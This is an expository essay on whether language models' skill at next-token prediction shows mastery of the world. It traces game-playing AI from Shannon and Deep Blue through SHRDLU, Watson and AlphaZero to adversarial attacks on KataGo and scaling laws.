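# Does mastering language as a game show that AI can master the world?

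## The inference from a game to the world, and the terms needed to judge it

Large language models are neural networks that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further afterwards. They now write as well as many experts, but people disagree about what that shows. Sceptics compare it with computer chess, where programs overtook every human player without becoming any good at the warfare the pieces depict. Their opponents reply that text, unlike chess, covers every subject, so a system must model the world to predict it well.

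The inference from a game to the world is as old as AI research. William Benzon, in New Savanna's *AI, Chess, and Language 1* (2024), recalls that early researchers considered chess the highest form of human intelligence and expected full artificial intelligence to arrive when a machine beat the best players. An essay that the Hannah Arendt Center (2023) quoted soon after the language model GPT-4 appeared applies the same reasoning to language. It argues that language is the operating system of human culture and that a machine that masters it holds the "master key" to civilisation. The Christian Post reported that the historian Yuval Noah Harari made a similar argument at Davos in January 2026 and extended it to anything made of words, including religion.

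Set out in steps, the inference runs as follows:

1. A system excels at a symbolic game.
2. The game represents some part of reality.
3. Whatever masters a representation has mastered the thing represented, or is close to doing so. (People seldom state this step.)
4. So the system is competent at that part of reality, or soon will be.

Chess and war are the clearest example. The board shows two armies, and the association is so familiar that an entry in Today in Science History's *Chess Quotes* defines chess as a "Symbol of military tactics" and adds that all great generals play it well. Yet beating the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 did not make IBM's Deep Blue fit to command a battalion. Deep Blue did excel at chess, and chess does loosely depict a battle, so the fault must lie in step 3. Finding it requires looking at which aspects of war chess leaves out.

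### What a game supplies

Here, a game is a task with fixed rules, a known set of moves and a score for measuring success. In an open-ended domain, the relevant facts, permitted actions and measure of success are not all given in advance, and they can change.

| What a game supplies | Chess | War |
|---|---|---|
| A full description of the state | Both players see every piece | Commanders guess at the enemy's strength, supplies and morale |
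| A closed list of moves | The rules settle what is legal | An army can go round the fortress, or find an ally |
| Stable rules | The same tomorrow as today | New weapons and new entrants alter what is possible |
| A quick and exact score | Win, loss or draw | Historians may still be arguing over who gained |
| Unlimited retries | A program can play millions of games | Nobody can replay a lost campaign |

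The mathematician John von Neumann thought chess so different from real life that he would not call it a game. Jacob Bronowski recalled him calling it "a well-defined form of computation", with a right procedure in every position, whereas real life consists of bluffing and guessing what the other man expects. (According to Today in Science History's *Bluff Quotes*, the wording is presumably Bronowski's.) The Maginot Line shows the danger of assuming that an opponent has only a fixed set of moves. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*, Nassim Nicholas Taleb recalls that the French built their wall along the previous German invasion route, and Hitler went around it.

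These features come in degrees, and people can create them. Rao, in *the curiously playable universe*, calls a domain playable when someone can compress it into a state, the available actions are fairly stable, players can repeat it and get feedback, and earlier lessons still apply later. Poker involves hidden information and markets change their own rules, so both are only partly playable. Rao argues that mathematicians spent a century making much of their subject playable, to the point where software can now check a proof mechanically. NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarizes a related point from Julian Togelius and colleagues, that programming has clear rules, well-defined goals and immediate feedback from testing. The boundary between games and the world may therefore shift from one decade to the next.

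Even a perfect game is played in a world that contains relevant information the game leaves out. Rao describes a match in July 2026 in which Shin Jin-seo, the strongest human Go player, took a two-stone handicap against the superhuman program KataGo, lost once and then won twice. Shin steered towards simple, familiar positions because he knew which program he was facing and how it tended to play. KataGo had no comparable information about him, since the state of a Go board doesn't include the opponent's identity. The result does not show that Shin is as strong as KataGo, because the handicap was large and the program had limited time and hardware.

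### Three accounts of the gap

Taleb, who writes about uncertainty, named one version of the error the ludic fallacy, from the Latin word for a game. In the *Glossary* of *The Black Swan* (2007) he defines it as "basing studies of chance on the narrow world of games and dice", and adds that in real life the rules themselves are uncertain. His best example is a casino that suffered large losses unrelated to the odds at its tables. According to Shortform, they included a huge fine over a tax form and a ransom that the owner paid from the casino's funds after someone kidnapped his daughter. Such events cost almost a thousand times as much as cheating did. Koster's *The ludic fallacy* quotes Taleb's explanation for why the error persists, which is that researchers study games and dice because those are the things they succeed in modelling.

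Taleb looks at the rules, while Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, look at how well the setting where someone learns matches the setting where they use the lesson. In a kind environment the two match closely. In a wicked one they differ systematically, and experience misleads. Their opening case is a New York physician who diagnosed early typhoid by feeling patients' tongues and was invariably right, because his hands were spreading the disease. A more ordinary and more useful example is a manager who hires only people with high test scores and so never finds out how the others would have performed. Hogarth and colleagues write about human judgement and do not discuss chess, but their definition still applies because kindness depends on both settings. A million games of chess are kind preparation for the next game but wicked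 preparation for a war. They also warn that larger samples might not help where the mismatch is systematic, which matters for any plan to close the gap with more data.

Gigerenzer (2023), in *Psychological AI*, puts the weight on stability. His stable-world principle holds that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data. Behind it stands a distinction from decision theory. In a small world the decision maker knows every possible future state and every consequence; in a large world that list is incomplete or changes unexpectedly, and no meaningful probabilities attach to it. Gigerenzer counts chess and Go as stable. (Savage, whose work he draws on here, had put chess beside planning a picnic as a case where applying the theory would be ridiculous, because nobody can work the game through. A problem can be perfectly defined and still beyond calculation.)

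Gigerenzer's main evidence is Google Flu Trends, a system that estimated flu-related visits to doctors from search queries. Engineers trained it on data from 2003 to 2007, and when swine flu arrived out of season in 2009, it predicted too few visits for months. A rule that repeated the most recent week's figure had a mean error of 9% between 2007 and 2015, against 20% for Google's system. This result is striking, though narrower than the principle. Instability makes prediction harder for complex models, but they can still outperform simple ones. In another test he reports, the simple rule was competitive one or two weeks ahead, while a neural network did best at three to four.

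Stability is also not enough by itself. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* applies the principle to medicine and adds the requirement that the task be structured, meaning that it has a single best solution that someone could in principle find. When the right choice depends on what a particular patient prefers, there would be no score to judge it by, even on a ward where nothing ever changed.

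### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model to make that token more probable. The program repeats this step an enormous number of times. To produce text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

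The prediction loss measures how well this goes. It is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that came next:

loss = −(1/N) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + … + log p(token N | all earlier tokens)]

Here N is the number of tokens, and the upright bar means "given". A lower loss is better, and a model that gave probability 1 to every correct token would have a loss of zero. For example, if each word in "Armies need food" is one token, a model might give "Armies" a probability of 0.01 as the opening word, "need" 0.10 after "Armies", and "food" 0.25 after "Armies need". With natural logarithms, the three terms are 4.61, 2.30 and 1.39, and their average is about 2.77. A model choosing evenly among about sixteen tokens at each step would have the same loss. If more training raises the probability of "food" to 0.50, the last term falls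 to 0.69 and the loss to about 2.53.

That small improvement illustrates much of the dispute. The model may have come to represent something about supply, or it may have seen the phrase more often, and the loss is 2.53 in either case. If the text had said "Armies need glory", the same shift towards "food" would probably have raised the loss, because the loss measures how well the model's predictions match the text, whether or not the text is true.

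As a task, next-token prediction is about as pure a game as chess. The tokens so far are the whole state available to the model, the vocabulary is a closed list of moves, the rules never change, the score is exact and immediate, and the training program can repeat the exercise as often as its operators will pay for. The subject matter of the text has no such limits, and it includes things, such as bridges, that a written description cannot replace. Benzon, who admits to knowing little about computer chess, puts the contrast well: chess has a small and well-defined footprint in the physical world, so written notation is entirely adequate for playing it, while the footprint of language is large and poorly defined.

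The three accounts of the gap apply to text unevenly. The prediction task is stable, but its subject matter keeps changing after the training text ends. Text is also a filtered sample, rather like the manager's files, because people write down what they think is worth writing and leave out much of what everyone present could see. How much that filtering matters is an empirical question. The range of the sample counts in favor of the inference, since a large body of text contains a great deal about subjects such as logistics that a record of chess games leaves out entirely.

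Ludwig Wittgenstein's term "language-game" can mislead here, because it means speech that is part of an activity, as when a builder calls for a slab and his assistant brings one. This is almost the opposite of a closed game, since the words get their meaning only from the work around them.

### Four claims that the dispute runs together

The claim that mastering the game shows mastery of the world can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

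It can mean that skill learned on one task transfers to another without new training. Game-playing programs have a poor record of this. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, but *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for Go cannot play chess. Togelius and colleagues note that changing the colours or positions on a screen can leave a trained video-game agent ineffective.

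Or it can mean that the method transfers, so that a new system trained the same way succeeds at a new task. AlphaZero is good evidence for this. *Learning to Play* describes the achievement as three almost identical systems, each with its own speciality. Anyone who moves from "the method worked again" to "the system can do it" has changed the claim without saying so. The method also needs a score and repeated attempts, which a new domain may not offer.

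A further claim is that the model contains a world model, an internal representation of a situation that it can update and use to predict what follows from an action. Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, denies this, citing as a symptom an illegal chess move in which an opponent's pawn is slid sideways across the board. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, provide some evidence for the claim. They replaced most or all of the content words in a text with nonsense strings, and language models could still turn "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". Evidently the structure of text determines far more of its content than one might have guessed. However, recovering a sentence about a chair is a much smaller achievement than keeping track of where the chair is.

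*Statistics is not measurement* contends that readers supply the link between words and world, and asks doubters to look at machine-written text in a language they cannot read. This thought experiment shows something about the reader but leaves open what the network has represented. Test scores do not settle that question either. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) introduces KinGPT, a language model with 25 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that can do nothing but chess puzzles. KinGPT outperformed recent open-source chess-trained language models on a large sample of beginner-level puzzles. A model can evidently do well on such a test by matching patterns, so even a higher score would not show that another model understands the game.

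The last claim, about forecasting, is that success at one task makes later success at others more likely. This could be true even if the other three claims were false, because researchers who solved one problem can take their money and computers to the next and use different methods there. It could also be false for a method that had transferred several times, if the next domain were less like a game. And a forecast can come true for reasons other than the forecaster's. In 1958 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who studied how chess masters think, predicted that a computer would beat the world champion within ten years. It took thirty-nine, and as Gigerenzer observes, the computer that did it won by calculating fast, not by imitating the masters as Simon had expected.

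## Chess, quiz shows and Go as tests of intelligence, 1950 to 2019

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) worked out how a computer could play chess before any computer had done so. He admitted that the problem was "perhaps of no practical importance", but hoped that solving it would help people tackle more significant ones. He listed eight kinds of machine that might follow, including machines to translate languages, carry out logical deductions, orchestrate melodies and make strategic decisions in simplified military operations. He thought all eight were possible in the immediate future.

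Shannon hoped that engineers who had learned to handle chess positions on a computer could use similar techniques on words or circuits. He chose chess largely because, as a game, it has exactly defined moves and an exact goal, and is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. He added that people generally believe skilful chess requires thinking. A successful machine would therefore force them "either to admit the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or to narrow what they meant by the word, though he did not say which they should do.

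Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon were bolder in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958). They wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Presumably they reasoned that people have to plan, remember and judge to play chess well, so a machine that played well would do these things too. That same year, Simon and Newell forecast that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. According to AGIRecord, a website that tracks predictions about AI, the strongest programs were still well below master level in 1968.

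Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, took the idea furthest in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He ended one chapter with ten questions and speculations about AI, which he offered only as personal opinions. Asked whether there would ever be chess programs that could beat anyone, he answered no, in a passage quoted in Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Programs might come to beat everyone, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and might turn down a game because they would rather talk about poetry. He was making general intelligence a precondition for beating everyone at chess, so a single program that beat the best players and could do nothing else would prove him wrong.

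### How Deep Blue won

IBM built that program using the basic procedure Shannon had described. He began by showing why a computer cannot work a chess game out to the end. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰. Shannon wrote that a machine examining one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his figures actually give about 10¹⁰⁶ years. At the other extreme, a program can pick legal moves at random. Shannon played a few games against that strategy and usually gave checkmate in four or five moves.

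Shannon's solution was to look a few moves ahead and then estimate the value of the resulting position with an evaluation function, which gives each position a number. In his example, a queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The king counts 200, more than all the other pieces together, so that the program never trades it away. The program subtracts Black's total from White's and makes small adjustments for weak pawns and the number of moves available to each side.

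The program then picks the move whose worst outcome is best, a procedure called minimax. In Shannon's illustration, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine final positions to evaluate. Black's best reply holds White to +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White plays the first. A deeper search repeats the procedure, taking the highest value wherever White is to move and the lowest wherever Black is.

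Much of that work is unnecessary. Once the program has found that White's first move guarantees +1, it can reject the second move if the first reply it tries gives −7. It doesn't need to check the other two replies, because Black will choose that one or something even better for Black. If the program also tries Black's best reply first after White's third move, it evaluates five positions instead of nine and reaches the same decision. Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta pruning.

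The Chessprogramming Wiki gives the general formulas. With b moves in every position and a search n moves deep, counting both sides' moves, the number of final positions is:

- without pruning: bⁿ
- with ideal pruning: b^(n/2 rounded up) + b^(n/2 rounded down) − 1

For chess, b is about 35. At a depth of 8, or four moves by each side, the first formula gives about 2.3 trillion positions and the second gives 3,001,249. Ideal pruning requires trying the best move first at every point. No program can do this reliably, because one that could would not need to search. But good programs come close, and researchers have reported search trees within 50% of the minimum size. The table shows the effect of this saving for a machine that examines 200 million positions a second, the average speed Deep Blue's designers reported.

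| Depth | Positions without pruning | Positions with ideal pruning | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 | under 0.01 seconds | negligible |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 | 9 seconds | under 0.001 seconds |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million | 3.1 hours | 0.015 seconds |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.7 billion | 535 years | 18 seconds |

Pruning roughly doubles the depth a machine can reach in a given time. Deep Blue's speed came from 480 chips that IBM designed only for chess. The designers aimed to put every evaluation term they could find in chess books onto the chip, plus terms to cover the known weaknesses of computer players. They also left a way to attach more hardware if new weaknesses appeared.

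Even so, the match was close. Deep Blue won two games, drew three and lost one (Newman, 2025, *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*). In the decisive last game, it sacrificed a knight early on, and Kasparov resigned after nineteen moves. The sacrifice was the most striking move of the game, but it came from a library of openings that human experts had prepared and owed little to Deep Blue's search.

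### Why the procedure stayed on the board

Almost every part of this procedure is specific to chess. One part of the program lists the legal moves for pieces such as bishops and pawns. Another updates the board after each move, without error, because the rules are exact. The evaluation function measures things like open files and weak pawns, so it couldn't evaluate a supply line. Taking the lowest value at Black's turn is correct only because whatever White gains, Black loses. Most negotiations and wars don't work like that, since both sides can end up worse off.

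The general idea that remains is to look ahead on the assumption that the opponent will reply as well as possible. Programmers did carry this idea to draughts and other board games, writing new rules and a new evaluation function each time. They got stuck at Go, long before anyone could have tried the method on a battle. Go is also a game of perfect information with simple rules, but a position has about 250 legal moves, so a search to depth 8 involves some 7.8 billion final positions even with ideal pruning, about 2,600 times as many as in chess. Go programmers also had no equivalent of counting a queen as 9 points, because all the stones are alike and a stone's value depends on the pattern around it.

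Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote his review after an earlier match, in 1996, which Kasparov won. He listed elementary questions about chess that Deep Blue could not answer, such as whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one, or simply what checkmate is. All it could do, he wrote, was "generate a next move of extraordinary quality". This is stronger evidence against the inference than Deep Blue's inability to discuss poetry, because the missing knowledge was about chess itself. (Current language models can answer both questions, and this is one way in which the comparison with Deep Blue is unfair to them.)

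Davis still thought Hofstadter had been right about something deeper. He argued that Kasparov won in 1996 by stepping outside the game, noticing where the program was weak and steering towards those positions. Davis allowed that a faster machine might soon defeat even a player who could do this, and one did in 1997. His general point still holds, because Deep Blue relied on engineers to look at the game from outside and add evaluation terms to cover its weaknesses.

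So Hofstadter was wrong about what beating everyone at chess would require. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, a collection of reasons to doubt that larger language models alone will lead to AGI, describes this as a common mistake, in which people assume that a system must be able to do one thing before it can do another, and then discover that it need not. Tree search was enough to outplay every human, though many people had thought that a program would have to plan with abstract concepts such as control of the centre.

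Hofstadter responded by changing his view of what chess could show. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes him as saying, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He added that it tells us nothing about how people play. He was right, but his response also gives up the link between chess and general ability that had made chess seem such a good test. In people, great skill at chess comes with a good deal of general ability, but the match showed that a machine can have that skill without any general ability.

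### Toy blocks and successful first steps

Work on language began with similar optimism. According to New Savanna, the Israeli logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel organised the first conference on machine translation in 1952, and two years later IBM demonstrated a system that automatically translated some Russian text into English. The demonstration used a vocabulary of only about 250 words, but newspapers reported it as the start of something much larger.

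Bar-Hillel became a critic, and in a 1960 report he asked how a computer could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a little boy looking for his toy box. "Pen" must mean a playpen, because a box does not fit inside a writing pen, but neither grammar nor a dictionary supplies that fact. A program would need general knowledge about the sizes and uses of things, and he thought it hopeless to try to give a machine an encyclopaedia of such knowledge.

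A decade later, a program called SHRDLU seemed to meet his challenge. Terry Winograd wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1968 and 1970. It held typed conversations about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and moved the objects with a simulated robot arm. When a user asked it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box, SHRDLU worked out which block the word "it" referred to, printed its interpretation and carried out the instruction. It could also answer questions about why it had taken earlier actions.

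The program parsed the sentence, turned its meaning into a small procedure, and ran that procedure against a list of facts about the table. "Red" meant a matching label in the list, and "on top of" meant a recorded relation between two objects. The list was complete because Winograd had created the table. SHRDLU could update the list after every action and use it to plan the next one, so it had an exact world model by the definition used here. But the model covered only one table, and its quality did not indicate how hard it would be to add a second.

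One exchange in Winograd's published dialogue shows the difficulty. The user states that he owns the blocks that are not red, but nothing that supports a pyramid. He then asks whether he owns the box, and the program correctly answers no. The program treats ownership as just another label. In ordinary life an owner can lend a thing, sell it or complain to the police when it disappears, but the program can't infer any of this from the label. It would also need facts about money, promises and other people, and each of these would require more facts. Winograd later recalled in an oral history interview that he had worked through the dialogue line by line, and that a question unlike those in it might well have failed. By the 1980s he had given up the approach and was writing about its limits.

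The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that such "micro-worlds" worked because their designers had removed everything that gives everyday life its meaning, and that researchers could not join them together to form the everyday world. He liked his brother Stuart's comparison, that one might as well say the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Bar-Hillel had already given the name "fallacy of the successful first step" to the general mistake of assuming that once a machine can do a little, the rest requires only more of the same work.

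*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* offers more recent examples. Decision trees, which classify things through a series of yes-or-no questions, can reach 45% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs, but nobody can use them to reach 99%. Alpha-beta search with clever heuristics beats every human at chess but not at Go. The paper also suggests, less convincingly, that convolutional networks, which are good at recognising objects in images, cannot recognise events in video. Researchers had extended such networks to classify actions in video clips with some success. It is often hard to tell from a method's early success whether it can go further.

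Bar-Hillel's own example supports the same conclusion. He was right that the translation methods of 1960 could not handle his sentence about the playpen, and right about the kind of knowledge they lacked. Current language models handle the sentence easily, although nobody wrote out facts about playpens for them. The fallacy is therefore a reason to treat an early success as weak evidence about later ones, but it does not show that later ones are impossible. Judging whether they are possible requires asking why the first step worked and whether the same reason still applies at the next. SHRDLU worked because its list of facts was complete, and nobody had a realistic prospect of completing such a list for a kitchen or a city.

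### Watson, from the quiz to the clinic

IBM's next famous system, Watson, had to answer questions on almost any subject. In February 2011 it played the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's most successful contestants. Watson won with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. The show's clues are often indirect or rely on puns. Watson, which had no internet connection, searched a large store of text for possible answers and used many separate programs to score the evidence for each. It combined the scores into a confidence estimate and pressed the buzzer only when that estimate was high enough.

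*Jeopardy!* is much closer to language than chess is, but it is still a game. Every clue has one accepted answer, which is nearly always somewhere in published text, and an unsure contestant can stay silent. In one final round, where contestants had to answer, the category was US cities and Watson answered Toronto. It had bet only $947, so it lost very little.

IBM presented the win as a step towards medicine. In 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas began working with the company on the Oncology Expert Advisor, a system meant to read patients' records and the medical literature and suggest treatments. The project ended before doctors had used the system to treat patients outside pilot tests. Auditors from the University of Texas System put the cost at about $62 million, of which roughly $39 million went to IBM and $21 million to the consultancy PwC.

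The MD Anderson project failed for a mix of reasons, though many people cite it as proof that skill at a quiz is worthless in a hospital. The auditors mostly criticised its management. Staff had gone around the usual purchasing rules, and the centre had paid some fees whether or not the work was finished. MD Anderson also changed its electronic records system during the project, and the advisor did not work with the new one. The auditors said they were giving no opinion on the advisor's scientific merits. Matthew Herper, who reported the story for Forbes in 2017, also described trouble with contracts, deadlines and technology.

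The best evidence about the technology came later, from a paper on the project that tested how well the system extracted information from patients' records. According to Eliza Strickland's *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care* (2019), the system was right at least 90% of the time on clear-cut items such as a diagnosis, but only about 65% of the time on anything that depended on timing, such as the order in which a patient had received treatments. One would expect this sort of weakness in a system first built for a quiz, because a *Jeopardy!* clue contains everything a contestant needs to recognise the answer, while a patient's notes contain abbreviations, copied errors and gaps, and a doctor has to put them in order before there is a question to answer.

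IBM had also made the weaker claim that its method, rather than the machine's skill at the quiz, would transfer to medicine. Nobody expected the machine to advise on leukaemia without further work, and engineers spent years adapting and retraining it. The attempt to transfer the method failed at MD Anderson, but the project was badly managed, so it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to the method.

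### AlphaZero and the perfect simulator

A different approach succeeded at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo, trained partly on records of human games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, trained without human games. Shannon had regretted that his machine would not learn from its mistakes. He had imagined a second program that would adjust the evaluation function according to the results of games, but thought the methods then available impractical. AlphaZero is in effect a practical version of that idea, with a neural network in place of the handwritten formula.

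David Silver and colleagues described its training in *Science* in 2018. It repeats the following loop:

1. The network receives a position and produces two outputs. One, p, is a probability for each legal move. The other, v, is a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. A search program explores the moves that follow, 800 times for each decision. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has not tried much. The share of the search that each move receives becomes a new and usually better set of probabilities, π.
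3. The program plays a move according to π and continues, playing both sides, until the game ends with a result z.
4. A training program adjusts the network so that v moves closer to z and p moves closer to π. The improved network then plays the next games.

Leaving aside a small term that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large, the quantity that training reduces is:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

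The sum runs over the legal moves a. The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second has the same form as a language model's prediction loss, with the search's move probabilities in place of the next word in a text. AlphaZero's network learns to match a search that is somewhat better than the network itself, rather than text that people wrote, so its target improves as the network does.

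AlphaZero trained for nine hours, playing some 44 million games against itself on thousands of specialised processors. It then played a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, at the time the leading chess program, winning 155 games, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 60 million. Shannon had suspected that a little selection would greatly improve on blind trial and error, and AlphaZero used its network to make that selection. Newman notes that Stockfish has since adopted neural networks too, and describes its strength as a combination of such networks and classic programming.

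The method transferred well, although chess, Go and shogi each needed a separate network. MuZero (2019) reached similar strength in the three board games and broke the record on a standard set of Atari video games. Later DeepMind systems used related training for problems that researchers could set up as games. AlphaTensor, for example, treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a single-player game. In 2022 it found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49, although this works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

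A computer can simulate all these problems exactly. AlphaZero depends on this in both search and training. Its search must compute the exact position that follows from each move it considers, including moves that nobody makes in the actual game. Its training requires millions of finished games, each with a correct result. The rules of chess provide a perfect simulator that takes almost no computation to run, but no one has anything similar for a war, a company or a patient.

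An approximate simulator helps less than one might expect, because search looks for whatever scores best. If the simulator wrongly predicts that some odd action will work, the search tends to find and choose that action. A general who planned this way could end up with a campaign that depends entirely on an error in the map. MuZero removed part of the problem by learning its own model of what follows from each action and using that model to search. But it learned the model by playing the real games an enormous number of times, and those games also ran on a computer.

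### Holes in the mastery of Go

Even within a game, a superhuman record can hide serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues attacked the Go program KataGo, which learned through self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained a second program solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo. The attacker used a similar search, but it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas AlphaZero assumes that its opponent would choose moves as it does.

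Many Go players dismissed the first successful attack, which relied on a technicality of scoring. In the second, which was much harder to dismiss, the attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. A competent amateur would see the danger, but KataGo usually does not detect it until it is too late to save the ring, and it then loses so many stones that the game is over. This attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings that made it superhuman against ordinary opponents. It remained effective when the researchers gave KataGo far more time to search, and it worked on other strong Go programs without retraining.

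The attacking program was not a great Go player, and it won by provoking this one kind of blunder. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied its games, learned the trick and beat a KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. This supports Davis's point about stepping outside the game, although a program found the weakness first.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others, which were to train the program against a series of new attackers and to replace its network with one of a different design. The defences gave some protection against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won roughly 80 to 90% of games against each defence. Most of the new attacks were versions of the ring.

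Almost nobody could beat KataGo by playing normally, and even Shin Jin-seo needed a handicap, but these results change what "mastered" means. KataGo learned from games between copies of itself. Nothing in those games led either copy to build the strange rings, so the training hardly ever tested them. A high average score shows that a system does well in the situations that usually come up, but an opponent can look for the others. Go is an unusually favourable case for AI because it has fixed rules, full information and unlimited practice, so there is little reason to expect fewer weaknesses in a domain that lacks all three.

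### Do critics keep moving the goalposts?

People who are impressed by AI often reply that no evidence would ever satisfy critics. People treated chess as a sign of intelligence until a machine won at it, and then dismissed it as mere calculation. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* says the same happened with Go and even with the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. The language model GPT-4.5 passed that test in 2025, and the news attracted little attention. The article credits Hofstadter with the argument that people redraw the borders of "real intelligence" to keep humanity distinctive. Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which was wrong about chess, contains a well-known version of this argument, attributed there to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, that AI is whatever hasn't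 been done yet.

The complaint has some force, because a critic who names a test, sees a machine pass it and then names another without explanation is not really testing anything. Shannon predicted this in 1950, when he wrote that people would have to accept mechanised thinking or restrict the concept of thinking further, and most of them restricted it. The standard has not always moved in the same direction, though. Shannon also recalled Edgar Allan Poe's essay on a famous nineteenth-century chess automaton, which treated perfect play as evidence of machinery rather than of a mind. Poe argued that a true machine would always win, so the automaton, which sometimes lost, must have a person hidden inside. He was right about the hidden person, but Shannon pointed out that his reasoning was bad.

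Newman has a kinder explanation for the shifting standard. Computers usually overtake people by doing a task differently, so onlookers feel that the machine isn't "really thinking", just as an aeroplane outpaces the sprinter Usain Bolt without really running. He also suggests that people may be bad at some of the tasks they admire. A cheap phone can multiply more pairs of thousand-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime, and nobody takes this as a sign of wisdom. On this view, chess was a poor test from the start, because it is orderly enough to be played well through trillions of precise calculations.

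Chess was useful only as a sign of other abilities. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play it superbly and still be unable to explain checkmate, so it was sensible to stop treating chess as such a sign. That is a good reason to drop a test, and it is different from protecting human pride. Similarly, a doctor who learns that a blood test gives false positives in some patients can stop relying on it for those patients without changing the definition of the disease.

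Accusing critics of bad faith does not show that a machine can do anything beyond its game. Even if every critic of Deep Blue had been unfair, the program still could not have commanded a battalion, and Watson would still have confused the order of a patient's treatments. Davis's questions are a fair example of how to avoid this argument, because he set them out before the 1997 match and anyone could have checked whether the next version of Deep Blue could answer them.

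The complaint is stronger against people who discount every new system equally. Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaZero's three networks were each built for one kind of contest, so it was reasonable to doubt that success in it meant much elsewhere. A single language model can hold a conversation, translate Bar-Hillel's sentence and answer Davis's questions about chess. Anyone who dismisses it because Deep Blue was narrow needs a further reason to think the language model is narrow in the same way.

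## The case that predicting text requires modelling the world, 2018 to 2024

OpenAI released its first GPT language model in 2018, and it needed further training for each use. GPT-2, a year later, could do a few tasks without any. If a user pasted in an article and typed "TL;DR:", the abbreviation people put before a summary online, GPT-2 would continue with a rough summary. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token, but a user could now put a few examples of a task in the prompt, and GPT-3 would often do the next one correctly. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) lists arithmetic, translation, anagrams and the analogy questions from an American university entrance test as tasks it could do.

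GPT-3 changed the dispute because one network could translate, do arithmetic and solve anagrams with no new training, whereas AlphaZero had needed a separate network for each game. This looked like skill transfer, though it was not a clean case, because the internet text GPT-3 learned to predict contains translated sentences, worked sums and solved anagrams, which gave it some unlabelled practice at each task. Still, no game-playing program had picked up a second skill in this way.

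### What scaling laws predict

Early in 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that prediction loss falls smoothly as developers increase a model's size, its training data and its computation. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the relationship in 2022 and fitted this formula:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here L is the loss in natural-logarithm units, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. The 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, mainly because text is partly unpredictable. These numbers apply to one type of network and one collection of text, and other collections give different numbers.

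| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla (Hoffmann's own model) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's size and data | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

According to the formula, GPT-3 was too large for its amount of training text, and Chinchilla did better with fewer parameters and more text. The model in the last row requires about a hundred times as much computation as Chinchilla and lowers the loss by only 0.12.

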